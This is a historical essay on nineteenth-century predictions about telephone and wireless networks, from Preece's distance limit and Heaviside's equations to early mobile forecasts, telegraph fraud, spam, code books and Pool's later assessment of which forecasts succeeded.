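| 1,100 | 91,000 | None |

People were also talking every day between Boston and Washington, where K × R was 26,250. The company built the Chicago line with its lighter wire and opened it in October 1892. These results also rule out the thirty-mile limit that Field gives for the years before loading coils, at least for heavy copper wire on poles.

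Some of the difference may have come from the instruments. The Americans used a new and more powerful transmitter, the "solid-back", whereas Preece had concluded from his Paris trials that distance depended only on the circuit. But Wetzler found that the lower part of Preece's scale agreed well with American experience and only the higher figures were badly wrong. Preece had based his rule on the lines he knew and applied it to lines unlike them.

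### What Preece left out

The missing quantity was inductance, which Preece called electromagnetic inertia. A current creates a magnetic field around its wire, and because that field stores energy, the current resists sudden change. In *The London Paris Telephone*, Preece treated inductance as one more cause of delay, then argued that he could neglect it "in toto" in a pair of copper wires.

Oliver Heaviside, a self-taught mathematician and former telegraph operator, argued in 1887 that inductance was what made long-distance speech possible. His analysis gives each short piece of line four properties, all per mile: resistance R, inductance L, capacitance C, and leakage conductance G, which measures how easily current escapes through the insulation. (L stood for length in Thomson's formula, but here it means inductance.) With V for voltage, I for current, x for distance and t for time:

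−∂V/∂x = RI + L ∂I/∂t

−∂I/∂x = GV + C ∂V/∂t

In the first equation, voltage falls along the wire because of resistance and because a changing current has to build up the magnetic field. In the second, current falls because some leaks away and some stays behind to charge the line. If the insulation is perfect, so that G is zero, the two combine into:

∂²V/∂x² = RC ∂V/∂t + LC ∂²V/∂t²

Without L, the last term disappears and the signal spreads like heat, which, as *Heaviside and Aether Models* points out, is Thomson's result. With L, the equation also describes a wave that travels at a definite speed, 1/√(LC). The last term hardly affects slow telegraph signals in an ocean cable, but it matters a great deal for speech because a voice makes the current change hundreds or thousands of times a second.

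Heaviside then found a condition under which a signal keeps its shape exactly:

R/L = G/C

A travelling wave carries equal amounts of magnetic and electric energy. Resistance drains the magnetic energy at a rate set by R/L, and leakage drains the electric energy at a rate set by G/C. If the rates are equal, the wave shrinks without changing shape. In Heaviside's example, a wave that falls from 1,000 to 900 units in the first 50 kilometres falls to 810 by 100 kilometres and 729 by 150. If the rates differ, the wave leaves a tail behind it, and overlapping tails blur the speech.

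On real lines R/L is far too large. *Development and Application of Loading for Telephone Circuits* (Shaw and Fondiller, 1926) gives figures for a standard American pair that put R/L at about 2,800 per second and G/C at no more than 24 in dry weather. Making the insulation leak would bring the two closer but waste the signal, and lowering R takes more copper, so the remaining option is to raise L.

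More inductance also makes the signal fade less. On a well-insulated line, and for vibrations fast enough that inductance outweighs resistance, the signal after x miles has fallen by the factor:

e^(−(R/2)√(C/L) · x)

Quadrupling L halves the exponent. Frequency doesn't appear in the formula, so high and low notes fade at the same rate and the voice remains recognisable. Shaw and Fondiller explain that a line with more inductance carries the same power at a higher voltage and a smaller current, which reduces the heat lost in the wire because that loss depends on the square of the current.

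Heaviside calculated what this meant for a 100-kilometre cable. The table shows how strong the current would be at the far end at different rates of vibration, as a percentage of a steady current's strength, converted from his figures.

| Vibrations a second | No inductance | The inductance he thought likely | Twice that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 58% | 70% | 81% |
| 400 | 29% | 44% | 66% |
| 800 | 10% | 31% | 58% |
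| 1,600 | 2% | 24% | 55% |
| 3,200 | 0.1% | 21% | 54% |

In the second column, the higher frequencies of the voice are almost gone, and a listener would hear a murmur. In the last column, nearly all frequencies above 400 vibrations a second keep their relative strengths.

Heaviside was more cautious than Preece about distance. He wouldn't name a limit, because it depended on how much distortion a listener could tolerate, and he thought only trials could determine it. But he predicted good speech on lines whose K × R was several times Preece's maximum, and the American tests confirmed this at two and three times that maximum.

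Heaviside wrote the calculation in the table in September 1887 but didn't publish it until his collected papers appeared in 1892. He and his brother Arthur, a Post Office engineer, had also prepared a paper on telephone circuits that contradicted Preece's published views. According to Grace's Guide, Heaviside suspected that Preece had blocked it.

### Coils on the line

Heaviside suggested hanging the wires further apart, or covering them with insulation full of iron dust. He and others also considered inserting coils of wire at intervals, but in 1893 he conceded that there was "no direct evidence" that inductance added this way helped. George Campbell, an engineer at AT&T, wrote in 1903 that others had tested coils without success, and that no one made progress until he and Michael Pupin, a Columbia University professor, independently took up the subject in 1899.

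They worked out how close together the coils had to be, and Pupin published his solution in May 1900. A few widely spaced coils reflect the waves back and forth, while many small ones act almost like inductance spread evenly along the wire. The line blocks a signal if there are fewer than about two coils per wavelength. Higher notes have shorter waves, so the spacing sets the highest note a line can carry. AT&T's early standard lines cut off at about 2,300 vibrations a second, which was enough for people to understand each other.

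Companies began using these loading coils commercially in about 1901. In one typical cable, the coils carried speech about four times as far, a range that would have required about eight times as much copper with thicker wire. Overhead lines gained less, because they already had some inductance. On the pair mentioned above, coils every eight miles raised the inductance tenfold and cut the loss per mile by more than half. Shaw (1944), in *The Conquest of Distance by Wire Telephony*, put the range of such lines at about 1,000 miles in 1906, the same as for unloaded wire with two and a half times the copper.

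The Royal Society's obituary, *Oliver Heaviside*, dates practicable long-distance telephony from Pupin's coils. This gives Pupin slightly too much credit, since New York and Chicago had already been connected by telephone for years. The coils made long-distance telephony much cheaper, especially over cables, but they only slowed the fading of a voice along the line, so they couldn't carry it across the continent. People in New York could talk to people in San Francisco in 1915 because engineers had learned to amplify the current along the way, which neither Preece's rule nor Heaviside's equations accounted for.

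Preece forecast better when he kept to the kinds of line he knew. At the end of his paper in Scientific American Supplement, he predicted that telephone wires in large cities would go underground in twisted pairs with low capacitance, and he mentioned an American wire insulated with paper. By 1906 cable of that kind dominated the Bell companies' local networks, and about 80 per cent of it was underground.

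### Strowger's exchange

On 10 March 1891 Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, received a patent for a telephone exchange that needed no operator. The usual story is that he suspected an operator of passing his customers to a rival. This may be true, but some equally neat stories about Western Union were invented.

The form of Strowger's switch that became common has a moving arm and a hundred contacts in ten rows of ten, each contact wired to a subscriber. A caller who wants number 47 sends four pulses of current, and an electromagnet lifts the arm one row for each. Seven more pulses turn it to the seventh contact in that row. With more switches in series, each extra digit gives the caller a choice of ten times as many lines. Callers made the pulses with push buttons at first, and with a dial from 1896. The first public exchange of this kind opened in La Porte, Indiana, in November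 1892.

The Bell companies' buildings and equipment are a better guide to what they expected than any slogan. By the beginning of 1906, according to Shaw, they had put new switchboards in all the large cities. These automated the signalling but still needed operators. Lifting the receiver lit a lamp on the board, so callers no longer had to turn a crank or maintain a battery at home. The companies' plans for the larger cities fixed the number, size and location of the exchanges about fifteen years ahead. Shaw's survey of the state of the art in 1906 doesn't mention automatic switching.

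Relying on operators was reasonable. An operator could find a doctor, explain a delay or connect a caller who knew only a name, while an automatic exchange left more of the work to the customer and required a complicated machine for every line. Independent companies had fewer manual switchboards to protect, and several bought Strowger's system. By the end of 1907 the independents had 3.1 million telephones to Bell's 3.0 million. Bell began installing automatic exchanges on a large scale in 1919. A journal was still reporting their introduction in Paris as news in October 1928, in the same issue as a life of Heaviside, Appleyard's *Pioneers of Electrical Communication* (1928).

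Strowger's patent therefore described the telephone exchange of the 1930s fairly well, while the trade's plans described the exchange of 1910. For nearly thirty years, an investor who followed the trade's view in 1891 would have done better than one who followed Strowger's.

### Crookes and the two friends

In 1888 Heinrich Hertz showed that an electric spark sends out waves that behave like light but are much longer. Several people soon thought of signalling with them. Fessenden (1908), a radio pioneer, credited the American engineer Elihu Thomson with suggesting this in an 1889 lecture. The Electrician's *Notes* for 10 April 1891 proposed using electric waves to reach lightships in fog.

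The fullest forecast came from the chemist and physicist William Crookes, whose article *Some Possibilities of Electricity* appeared in the *Fortnightly Review* on 1 February 1892. He had used some of the same words at an engineers' dinner the previous November. The article described the "bewildering possibility of telegraphy without wires". Crookes wrote that waves a yard or more long would pass through walls and a London fog, and that two friends within range of each other could agree on a wavelength, tune their instruments to it, and send Morse code as often as they liked.

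Crookes wrote that experimenters could already make waves and detect some of them at a distance, but still needed simpler transmitters for any chosen wavelength, receivers that responded only to a narrow band, and a way to aim the waves. He had also seen messages pass between rooms without a wire, in experiments that David Hughes had begun in 1879. Fahie's *A History of Wireless Telegraphy* prints Crookes's 1899 letter about them. Fessenden admired Crookes's grasp of the obstacles as well as the possibilities.

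By his own figures, Crookes overestimated how many wireless conversations could be kept separate. He imagined a receiver tuned to a wavelength of 50 yards that picked up everything between 45 and 55, and expected privacy because an eavesdropper would face "millions of possible wave-lengths". The longest wavelength in that band is about 22 per cent longer than the shortest, and only about eighty bands of that proportion fit between one yard and 3,000 miles. If large numbers of Londoners had used his instruments, their conversations would soon have interfered with each other.

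Crookes's other hopes in the article affect how much credit he should get for his wireless forecast. He opened *Some Possibilities of Electricity* by admitting how little anyone knew about what electricity is, yet went on to say that electricians should aim to control the weather and perhaps concentrate England's rain into fewer days. The wireless forecast was much better because he had listed the steps and seen a version working.

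That November, Preece sent messages near Cardiff without a connecting wire. The Spectator's *A Dreamy View of Mr. Preece's Experiment* recalled Crookes's article and described "dreaming dreams" about the result. Unlike the method Crookes had discussed, Preece's used a current in one long wire to induce a current in a parallel wire, so it was better suited to reaching an island than to connecting two friends on the move.

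### Carty's horizon

In 1891 the telephone engineer John J. Carty wrote in the "Prophets Column" of the *Electrical Review* that telephony without wires was one of the "interesting possibilities", and that the curvature of the earth was the only theoretical limit on its distance. Elon University quotes this from a 2005 book, so the wording and the date are both second-hand. Elon also calls him AT&T's chief engineer, a post he did not hold until 1907.

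If Carty had Hertz's waves in mind, his limit came from known physics. The waves travel in straight lines, like light, so a receiver beyond the horizon should pick up nothing. His claim that they could carry a voice was a guess, made when nobody had yet used them to send a public telegram. Fessenden transmitted speech over about a mile in December 1900. Progress was slow, and in August 1902 The Electrician (1902) complained that one system sold as wireless telephony often used wire longer than the distance it covered.

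Carty's physics was correct but, like Preece's, incomplete. He was too pessimistic about wireless signals travelling beyond the horizon because he, like everyone else, had not allowed for an electrified layer of the upper atmosphere. This layer bends long waves back towards the ground, which is how Marconi's signal from Cornwall reached Newfoundland in 1901.

Elon University also quotes him as expecting a world telephone system to lead to a common language and a great voice from the ether proclaiming "Peace on earth". The university gives no date for the remark, so it shouldn't count as part of the 1891 forecast. The remark repeats the promise of the 1858 cable almost word for word.

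### Ayrton's friend in the coal mine

W. E. Ayrton, a professor of electrical engineering, came closest to describing a mobile telephone when he spoke at the Imperial Institute in London on 15 February 1897 (date from the preface to Fahie's *A History of Wireless Telegraphy*, 1900). Marconi had signalled two miles the year before. Ayrton expected copper wires and gutta-percha to end up in museums. He predicted that someone who wanted to "telegraph to a friend" without knowing where the friend was would call in an electric voice that only a matching electric ear could hear, and ask "Where are you?" The answer might come from a mine, the Andes or the middle of an ocean, and no answer would mean the friend was probably dead.

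In Fahie's text, Ayrton said "telegraph", and the voice and ear may be only figures of speech for a transmitter and a tuned receiver, but he clearly predicted that people would call a person instead of a place. Edgar (2012), in *Excerpt from early C20th Children's Encyclopedia*, reproduces a later version in which the caller wishes "to speak to a friend", which makes the passage sound like a forecast of a pocket telephone.

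The prediction of a tuned receiver extended work already done in experiments, but the prediction of worldwide range was a guess. Such talk worried some investors, and Fahie mentions alarm that year among holders of telegraph securities. Other engineers expected wireless to serve only places that no cable could reach, which fairly described its main use, at sea, for the next twenty years.

### From private waves to mobile telephones

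| Forecast | Matches a mobile telephone | Doesn't match |
|---|---|---|
| Crookes, 1892 | Two people on the move, tuned instruments, coded messages | Morse code, a permanent wavelength for each pair |
| Carty, 1891 | Speech by radio | Nothing about individual users or moving callers |
| Ayrton, 1897 | Calling a person wherever that person is | Direct contact across the world, wires only in museums |

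All three imagined one instrument reaching another directly, as on the private telephone lines of 1877. By the 1890s there were telephone exchanges all over London, but neither Crookes nor Ayrton included one in his predictions about wireless.

Nearby callers on a mobile network share a limited range of frequencies. Suppose a city has 280 channels. If one tall mast serves everybody, the city can carry 280 calls at once. Engineers can instead divide the city into 100 small areas, called cells, each with its own weak transmitter. They give each cell 40 channels, choose different ones for its neighbours, and use the same 40 again a few cells away. The city can then carry 4,000 calls at once. Crookes had noticed that a weak transmitter might be heard only within a mile, but he treated this as a problem of secrecy. The short range also meant that two other people a few miles away could use the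 same wavelength.

A cellular network has to track which cell each telephone is in so that it can route calls there. When a caller drives from one cell to the next, the network also has to find a free channel in the new cell and move the conversation to it without a noticeable gap. Operators connecting calls by hand could not do this for thousands of moving callers, so mobile networks depend on automatic switching. Strowger's patent was therefore as much a precursor of the mobile network as Crookes's article, although nobody in the 1890s seems to have connected the two.

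The Bell companies offered a car telephone in St. Louis in 1946. Operators connected the calls, and the whole city shared only a few channels. Bell engineers described a system of cells the following year. Cellular service went on sale in Chicago in 1983, ninety-one years after Crookes wrote that wireless telegraphy might arrive "any day" and eighty-six years after Ayrton's lecture. The United States had 25 million subscribers by 1995, according to Elon University.

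Crookes was right about the telegraph, since Marconi was sending Morse code by wireless within a few years. Ayrton sensibly allowed more time for his own prediction, placing it when he and his listeners might be forgotten. Calling the friend he imagined in the middle of the ocean now requires a satellite, and calls to the bottom of a coal mine usually still require a wire.

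## Which features of later networks were foreseen, and which were missed

Ayrton imagined only a friend at the other end of the call, but *Punch*'s "The House Telegraph" had considered who else might use the wire in December 1858, when a company was planning to bring telegraph wires within 100 yards of every door in London. The article acknowledged that the wires could carry a dinner invitation, news of a birth, or a warning that an unwelcome visitor was on the way. But they would also put a man within five minutes of every creditor and every acquaintance who wanted a favour, while a disagreeable letter took three or four hours to reach him by post. "Solitude would become impossible," the article said, and it proposed a plate on the door to turn house telegrams away.

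The piece is a joke, but it contains a real forecast because the writer worked out who would send messages once sending them was easy, a question most serious forecasters didn't ask.

The table compares features of later networks with the earliest genuine prediction found for each. "Foreseen by another route" means that the writer expected different equipment to do the job. "Already practised but not projected" means that people did it on a nineteenth-century network, but no clear forecast that it would become common has been found. Most of the predictions appear in earlier sections, but Charles Bourseul's does not. Elon University credits Bourseul, a Frenchman, with devising a telephone in 1854, and he wrote that year that electricity would certainly carry speech one day.

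| Feature | Earliest genuine prediction found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Ronalds, 1823: governing from Portsmouth almost as promptly as from London | Foreseen |
| Reach | A *Mechanics' Magazine* correspondent, 1825: signals over 10,000 miles | Foreseen |
| Universal connection | Bell, 1878: any two places in a city, then distant cities | Foreseen |
| Long-distance speech | Bourseul, 1854 | Foreseen |
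| Video calls | Kate Field, 1878 | Foreseen |
| Mobile calls | Crookes, 1892, in Morse code; Ayrton, 1897, for calling a person anywhere | Foreseen by another route |
| Home entertainment | Bellamy, 1888: live concerts over telephone wires | Foreseen by another route |
| Publishing by anyone | Odoevsky, about 1840: household newspapers on paper, for acquaintances | Foreseen by another route |
| Fraud | Morse, 1838, on dishonest owners; none found on outsiders who corrupt the staff | Already practised but not projected |
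| Unsolicited advertising | Punch, 1858, on unwanted messages; none found on advertising | Already practised but not projected |
| Encryption | None found for general use | Already practised but not projected |
| Compression | None found for general use | Already practised but not projected |
| Online friendship | None found on strangers who meet by wire | Already practised but not projected |
| Search | None found | Missed |
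| Packet switching | None found | Missed |
| General-purpose computing | Ada Lovelace, 1843, for a machine standing alone | Missed as part of a network |

The hardest gaps to explain are the things that somebody was already doing.

### The Blanc brothers' mistakes

France's optical telegraph eventually had 556 stations along 4,800 kilometres of line, according to History of Information. By 1824 the Chappe family was promoting it to merchants as a way to send commodity prices, but the government kept the network for its own messages. Neatorama's *The First Cyberattack was Nearly 200 Years Ago* (2018) recounts how two bankers, François and Joseph Blanc, found a way to use it anyway ten years later.

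The Blanc brothers traded government bonds in Bordeaux, where prices followed those in Paris as soon as the news arrived by road. A trader who already knew which way Paris prices had moved could buy before the rise or sell before the fall. The brothers therefore needed to send only one fact a day, whether prices had gone up or down. Parisian Fields' *The Rise and Fall of the Visual Telegraph* (2017), which calls the second brother Louis, explains that they bribed operators to put deliberate mistakes into official messages. The mistake showed the direction of the market, and operators down the line copied it with the rest of the message. Officials took it for an accident, and an accomplice near Bordeaux could watch for it because the towers stood in plain view.

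*Chappe telegraph*, an encyclopedia article, dates the scheme from 1834 to 1836. The brothers were caught and tried, but they had broken no existing law and escaped punishment. In 1837, France passed a law against unauthorised signalling.

The danger soon became familiar to novel readers through Alexandre Dumas's *The Count of Monte Cristo*, which began to appear in 1844. The History Blog describes the scene in which the count bribes a telegraph operator to start a stock market panic and ruin an enemy. But Morse, Vail and Clay were arguing about who should own the electric telegraph, and the Blanc case helped neither side because a clerk could take bribes on a public or a private line.

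Elon University's summary of later forecasts includes the claim that the telephone would help criminals, but without an author or date. A prediction based on the Blancs' methods could also have been much more specific.

### The dentists' telegram

Late one evening at the end of May 1864, a man who signed himself "M.P." came home to Upper Grosvenor Street and found a telegram from Messrs Gabriel, dentists with whom he had never had any dealings. It announced that they would be available at 27 Harley Street from 10 till 5 until October. In a letter to *The Times*, reprinted in jmason.ie's *Telegraph spam in 1864* (2012), he asked by what right they disturbed him and called the practice an "intolerable nuisance". The London District Telegraph, which carried the message, was almost certainly the company whose plans *Punch* had mocked five and a half years before.

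Computer History Museum's *Telegraph "spam"* calls this advertisement one of the earliest known unsolicited electronic messages and notes that the cost of telegrams limited the practice. To illustrate with invented figures, if a telegram costs sixpence and a new patient brings a dentist £1 (240 pence) of profit, at least one recipient in 40 must become a patient for the advertisement to cover its cost. If a message costs a hundredth of a penny, one in 24,000 is enough. At that price, the dentist can afford to write to everybody instead of only to likely customers.

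Bulk telegrams did become a regular trade. Mental Floss quotes a 1928 handbook that describes "books" of identical telegrams, which firms sent to advertise special offers or collect debts. One New York sender reportedly filed more than 200,000 at once, after giving the telegraph company several hours' notice so it could keep extra operators on duty.

*Punch* had foreseen the annoyance but expected it to come from people the recipient knew, such as a creditor or a bore, who had a reason to trouble that particular person. Messrs Gabriel had no such reason. To foresee their messages, the writer would have needed to imagine messages cheap enough to send even if most were wasted.

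### Code books

Paying by the word also gave merchants a reason to send fewer words. A code book assigns a single word to each of thousands of useful phrases, and the sender and recipient keep identical copies. Chappe's code book and Ronalds's 1,000 ready-made messages had worked on the same principle. F. O. J. Smith, Morse's partner, published a code for the electric telegraph in 1845, and William Clauson-Thue's *ABC* code of the early 1870s became one of the best known.

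Suppose a merchant in Liverpool wants to cable New York (the message and the code are invented):

> Your letter of the tenth received. Buy five hundred bales of cotton at the best price you can get and ship by the first steamer.

That message is 25 words long. In the merchant's code book, "falcon" means "your letter of the tenth received", "garnet" means "buy five hundred bales of cotton", "harbour" means "at the best price you can get", and "island" means "ship by the first steamer", so the message becomes "falcon garnet harbour island". At a shilling a word, the usual Atlantic rate from 1888, it costs 4 shillings instead of 25, excluding the address. A firm that sent ten such messages a day for 300 days a year would save £3,150 annually.

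This is compression, and it works because business messages are repetitive. However, a small error can do great damage. A reader can usually guess a misspelt word in ordinary English, but one code word looks as plausible as another. In 1887 a Philadelphia wool dealer, Frank Primrose, telegraphed his agent in Kansas the word "bay", which meant "I have bought" in their code. The telegraph company delivered "buy". The agent bought a large quantity of wool, and Primrose lost more than $20,000. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Primrose v. Western Union* (1894) that the company owed him only the $1.15 he had paid for the telegram.

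A published code gave little secrecy, since a curious clerk could buy the same book. Some correspondents therefore numbered the words and agreed on a secret number to add to each word's number. If the secret number was 300, a sender who wanted word 1,250 sent word 1,550 instead, and the recipient subtracted 300. Robert Slater's telegraphic code of 1870 used this method.

Merchants and governments used both compression and encryption every day. Nobody seems to have forecast that later networks would do both automatically, for people who never think about either. One likely reason is that codes looked like a response to high prices, so a writer who expected messages to become cheap would expect people to stop using code books. Digital networks still use compression because pictures and sound contain far more data than any telegram.

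The economist William Stanley Jevons described a mathematical problem that later became the basis for a kind of encryption, though he was not thinking about messages. In *The Principles of Science* (1874), he asked which two numbers multiply to give 8,616,460,799, and thought it unlikely that anyone but himself would ever know. (They are 89,681 and 96,079.) He was showing that a calculation can be much harder to undo than to do. In the 1970s cryptographers used this difficulty, with much larger numbers, to build a cipher that let strangers exchange secrets without first agreeing on a key.

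### Friends on the wire

Telegraph operators didn't pay by the word, so when a line was quiet they could chat with operators in other towns, many of whom they had never met. Times Higher Education's *19th-century cyberspace* (1998), a review of Tom Standage's book *The Victorian Internet*, mentions marriage proposals and weddings in Morse code. Some operators, women as well as men, could send extremely fast.

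Ella Cheever Thayer had been a telegraph operator before she wrote the novel *Wired Love* (1880). Its heroine, Nattie Rogers, becomes fond of a distant operator whom she knows only as "C". Then a vulgar stranger visits her office, claims to be C, and disgusts her so much that she ends the friendship. The real C turns up later and identifies himself by tapping Morse code with a pencil. Thayer understood that people can grow close by wire without being sure who the other person is, and that an impostor can take advantage of this.

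One of the characters also jokes that some genius will invent an instrument that lovers can carry in their pockets and put to their ears to hear each other's voices. The joke appeared twelve years before Crookes described his two friends. Though only banter in a comic novel, it is closer to how people use mobile telephones than Crookes's Morse code is.

The courtship in *Wired Love* depends on both people being operators with free use of a line. An ordinary customer had to go through a clerk and pay for every word, which left little room for getting to know a stranger. The review in Times Higher Education calls Standage's parallels with the internet valid but superficial, and faults him for not showing how the price of telegrams reinforced class differences. The operators' friendships support the point about price, because few people without the job could use the telegraph this way.

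The telephone removed the clerk and, in many places, the charge for talking longer. People began to chat on it almost at once. Mark Twain's sketch "A Telephonic Conversation", quoted in *Is Telephony Making Us Stupid?* (Zimmer, 2010), describes him trying to write in 1880 while a member of the household talks on the telephone nearby.

### The campaign against idle gossip

American telephone companies spent decades discouraging customers from using the telephone to socialize. The sociologist Claude Fischer (1990), in *"Gardez le contact!" L'industrie du téléphone découvre la sociabilité*, argues that they did so because the telephone's promoters saw it as a descendant of the telegraph and assumed that people would use it the same way. In his account, customers alone made it a sociable instrument, despite the industry's resistance.

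His book *America Calling* supports this with advertisements, company documents, statistics and, as Bicycle Research Project (2013) notes, oral histories from 35 elderly people in three towns. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *Smooth Operator*, Fischer described notices in telephone directories that told subscribers to be quick and businesslike. Small Home Gazette's *One Long, Two Short—Hello?* (2019) quotes a 1904 salesmen's handbook that similarly suggests using the telephone to order dinner, reserve tickets, call a cab, invite friends and ask them to stay away, but not simply to talk to them. Rourke (2009), in *Why Social Media Is Like The Telephone Circa 1915*, describes a 1910 advertisement from Fischer's book that recommended the telephone for arranging holiday celebrations but didn't mention exchanging greetings on it.

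Telephone companies knew that customers used the telephone to chat, but at least one manager regarded this as a fault. In a 1909 survey, the manager classed 30 per cent of calls as "idle gossip", with an average length of seven and a half minutes, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Texting Isn’t the First New Technology Thought to Impair Social Skills* (2016). If the other calls averaged two minutes, gossip was the most popular use of the telephone, filling more than 60 per cent of the time on the lines.

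Fischer dates the change to the 1920s. By then cars were spreading much faster than telephones, and people had bought their early cars largely for pleasure. People from marketing and journalism were also replacing executives who had come from the telegraph business. One of the new leaders told a private conference that the company had been wrong to suppress social calls. He compared this to car makers telling their customers not to drive on Sundays. In 1923 Southwestern Bell adopted the slogan "Your Voice is You" and wanted subscribers to think of the telephone whenever they thought of distant friends or relatives.

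It is hard to date when the telephone business took an interest in social calls. Hubbard considered cheap service for "social purposes" in 1879, and *A Web Around the World, Part 6* (2022) quotes Bell's hope of being able to "chat pleasantly with friends in Europe" from his home in Boston. In 1911, a Californian company advertised the telephone as "a Blessing to the Farmer's Wife" that would keep her from being lonely. Lienhard, in *Telephone Use*, finds it odd that the people who made and sold telephones ignored social calls, which Bell had predicted.

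Another, simpler explanation for the companies' attitude is that many subscribers paid a flat rate, so a long chat brought in no extra money and kept a line busy. The Saturday Evening Post's *What The Operators Overheard in 1907* quotes an operator who complained that women talked about clothes on flat-rate telephones for three-quarters of an hour and that nobody could cut them off. Some of the friendlier advertising of the 1920s was for long-distance calls, which earned more the longer people talked. A 1921 Bell advertisement, for example, described a family exchanging gossip by telephone every Thursday night while "distance rolls away".

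Cost probably explains part of the resistance, but it doesn't fully replace Fischer's explanation. A company that objected only to unpaid chatter could have changed its rates or used sociability to sell more subscriptions, as AT&T eventually tried to do. The executive's remark about Sunday driving also sounds like an admission of a mistaken belief, which he would have had no reason to make if prices had been the whole problem.

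Women did much of the talking that the telephone companies disapproved of. Fischer argues, in an abstract reprinted in Moazedi (2020), that women "appropriated" an instrument that the industry had marketed mainly for business and secondarily for housework. According to Smithsonian magazine, businessmen forbade their wives to tie up the line. Forecasters who asked what the telephone was for usually asked businessmen.

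Fischer's study doesn't prove that users will turn every invention into a way of keeping in touch. LIRNEasia's *ICTs and loneliness* (2012) argues that users have done this with the car and the internet, but gives books and television as exceptions.

### Search without a network

Nobody before 1909 seems to have predicted that an ordinary person would type a question and have a distant machine find the answer, though several people came close to predicting part of it.

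Telephone subscribers already asked the operator questions. *A Web Around the World, Part 6* quotes a satirical magazine piece in which a housewife asks "Central" to remind her about the bread in the oven, and to check whether the 2.17 train is late before waking her for it. The operator could answer because she knew the town or could ring someone who did. A subscriber used to this service had little reason to imagine a machine providing it.

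Sound could also be stored. In the Vernes' 1889 story, a newspaper's subscribers have phonographs, and the Danish engineer Valdemar Poulsen patented a magnetic recorder in 1898. Recording History's *Early Telephone Surveillance Recording* reproduces a story in which a Mr Brown denies what he agreed to on the telephone, until a Mr Jones plays the call back from a spool of steel wire. Jones knows which spool he wants, but to find every call that mentioned a price among a thousand spools, he would have to listen to them all.

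Searching needs an index, and in 1895 the Belgian lawyers Paul Otlet and Henri La Fontaine began a card catalogue that they hoped would cover everything ever published. Their staff answered enquiries by post. Herman Hollerith's machines had counted the 1890 American census by making electrical contact through the holes in punched cards, and could also help clerks pick out cards that had a chosen combination of holes. Meanwhile, telegraph companies were punching messages into paper tape so that a machine could send them faster than an operator could by hand.

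By 1900 there were texts in a form that machines could read, machines that could select records, and a catalogue that people could query from a distance, but these belonged to different trades. Telegraph companies treated punched tape as waste once the message was sent, and Otlet's cards were written for clerks to read. Connecting them would have meant treating messages, catalogues and census returns as the same kind of thing, and hardly anyone had a reason to do that before computers.

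### Packets and computers

Telegraph offices came closer to packet switching than telephone exchanges did. A telegram from a small town went to a larger office, where a clerk dropped it into the basket for the next line, and so on to its destination. It carried its own address and waited in a queue at each office, but nobody split it into packets.

A telegraph manager would have gained little by splitting a message into parts. Suppose a 20-word message with a 5-word address has to cross four lines at 25 words a minute. Each office must take down the whole message before passing it on, so the journey takes four minutes, not counting time spent waiting at the offices. If the manager splits the message into four 5-word parts, each with the 5-word address, every part takes 24 seconds to cross a line, and an office can receive the second part while it sends on the first. The last part arrives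 after 2 minutes 48 seconds. This saves the customer just over a minute, which is little when a boy might take twenty minutes to deliver the message. The company, meanwhile, has to send 40 words instead of 25, and somebody has to put the parts in order.

Splitting messages into separately addressed packets suits computers much better than it suited the telegraph, because computers can read addresses with very little work and they send data in short bursts with long silences between them. Many computers can share a line by sending during each other's silences, and a long file doesn't hold up everyone behind it. Baudot's telegraph of the 1870s let several operators share one wire, but it gave each of them a turn at fixed intervals, whether or not they had anything to send. Engineers worked out packet switching in the 1960s, when there were computers that needed it.

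General-purpose computing was also missed as a feature of networks, although the idea itself already existed. In the 1830s, the English mathematician Charles Babbage designed an Analytical Engine that would follow instructions on punched cards. In notes published in 1843, Ada Lovelace argued that such a machine could work on anything whose relations could be expressed in symbols, and might even compose music. Wheatstone, a leading telegraph inventor, knew about the idea, since he had encouraged her to translate the French-language article to which she attached the notes. But neither he nor Lovelace seems to have proposed connecting the machine to a telegraph line.

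Observers probably failed to foresee the combination of calculating machines and the telegraph mainly because Babbage never finished his engine. Forecasters usually extend equipment they have seen working, and nobody had seen the engine work. Verne came close in *Paris in the Twentieth Century*, where the bank has both huge calculating machines with keyboards and a photographic telegraph, but he treats them as separate pieces of office equipment.

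The Bell engineer George Stibitz finally combined telegraphy and machine calculation in September 1940, when he let mathematicians in New Hampshire type problems on a teleprinter connected to a calculator in New York. The answers came back within about a minute. Even so, the calculator was not a general-purpose computer, since it could only do arithmetic with complex numbers.

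## How later scholars scored the predictions

By 1976 the telephone was a century old, and scholars could collect the early forecasts and compare them with what had happened. Ithiel de Sola Pool and several colleagues at MIT did this in a retrospective technology assessment. Their chapter "Foresight and Hindsight" appeared in 1977 in an anthology from MIT's seminars on the telephone's centenary, and Pool's book *Forecasting the Telephone* followed in 1983.

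### Who forecast the telephone well

Pool was used to counting things in texts. Etheredge (1997), in *What Next?*, recalls a project in which Pool and others coded 19,553 newspaper editorials by hand, word by word, for 416 symbols. When he studied the telephone, Pool was more interested in who had made the forecasts and how those people had reasoned than in counting. His group read what promoters, journalists, historians and sociologists had written between 1876 and the Second World War, and asked which forecasts were good, which went wrong, and why.

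Elon University lists the main themes of the forecasts in Pool's book. People predicted that the telephone would help democracy, take business from the post office, let workers leave the cities, change how armies fight, help doctors and the police, help criminals, relieve loneliness and ruin the art of writing. Some of these predictions are easy to score. Doctors and fire brigades did come to rely on the telephone, but the volume of American mail kept growing through most of the twentieth century.

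Other forecasts seem to contradict each other. Graham Rayman, in an essay on the telephone debate, notes that by 1902 some writers thought the telephone had made skyscrapers possible, because people no longer had to be at ground level to do business. Others thought it made a central location less important. Pool accepted that both had happened. A firm with telephones could, for example, put its clerks on the thirtieth floor and its warehouse ten miles away.

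The forecast that the telephone would defeat crime did badly. Pool pointed out that it came from journalists and reformers, not from the telephone's developers or experts on policing. He also complained that historians and social scientists had produced very few serious forecasts or analyses of the telephone's social effects.

Pool argued that some people forecast well because they combined technical knowledge with a business plan. Someone who means to sell a service has to know what the equipment can do and ask who will pay, how much, and what else somebody must build before the first customer gets anything useful. Bell's 1878 letter about a central office answers several of these questions, which a reformer who hoped the telephone would end crime could ignore.

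This fits Bell and Hubbard, but not everyone. The anonymous *Spectator* writer of 1879 knew nothing about machines and had nothing to sell, yet forecast the telephone's business uses very well. Preece had the technical knowledge and worked for an organisation that sold messages, but he told Parliament that the public would not take to the telephone.

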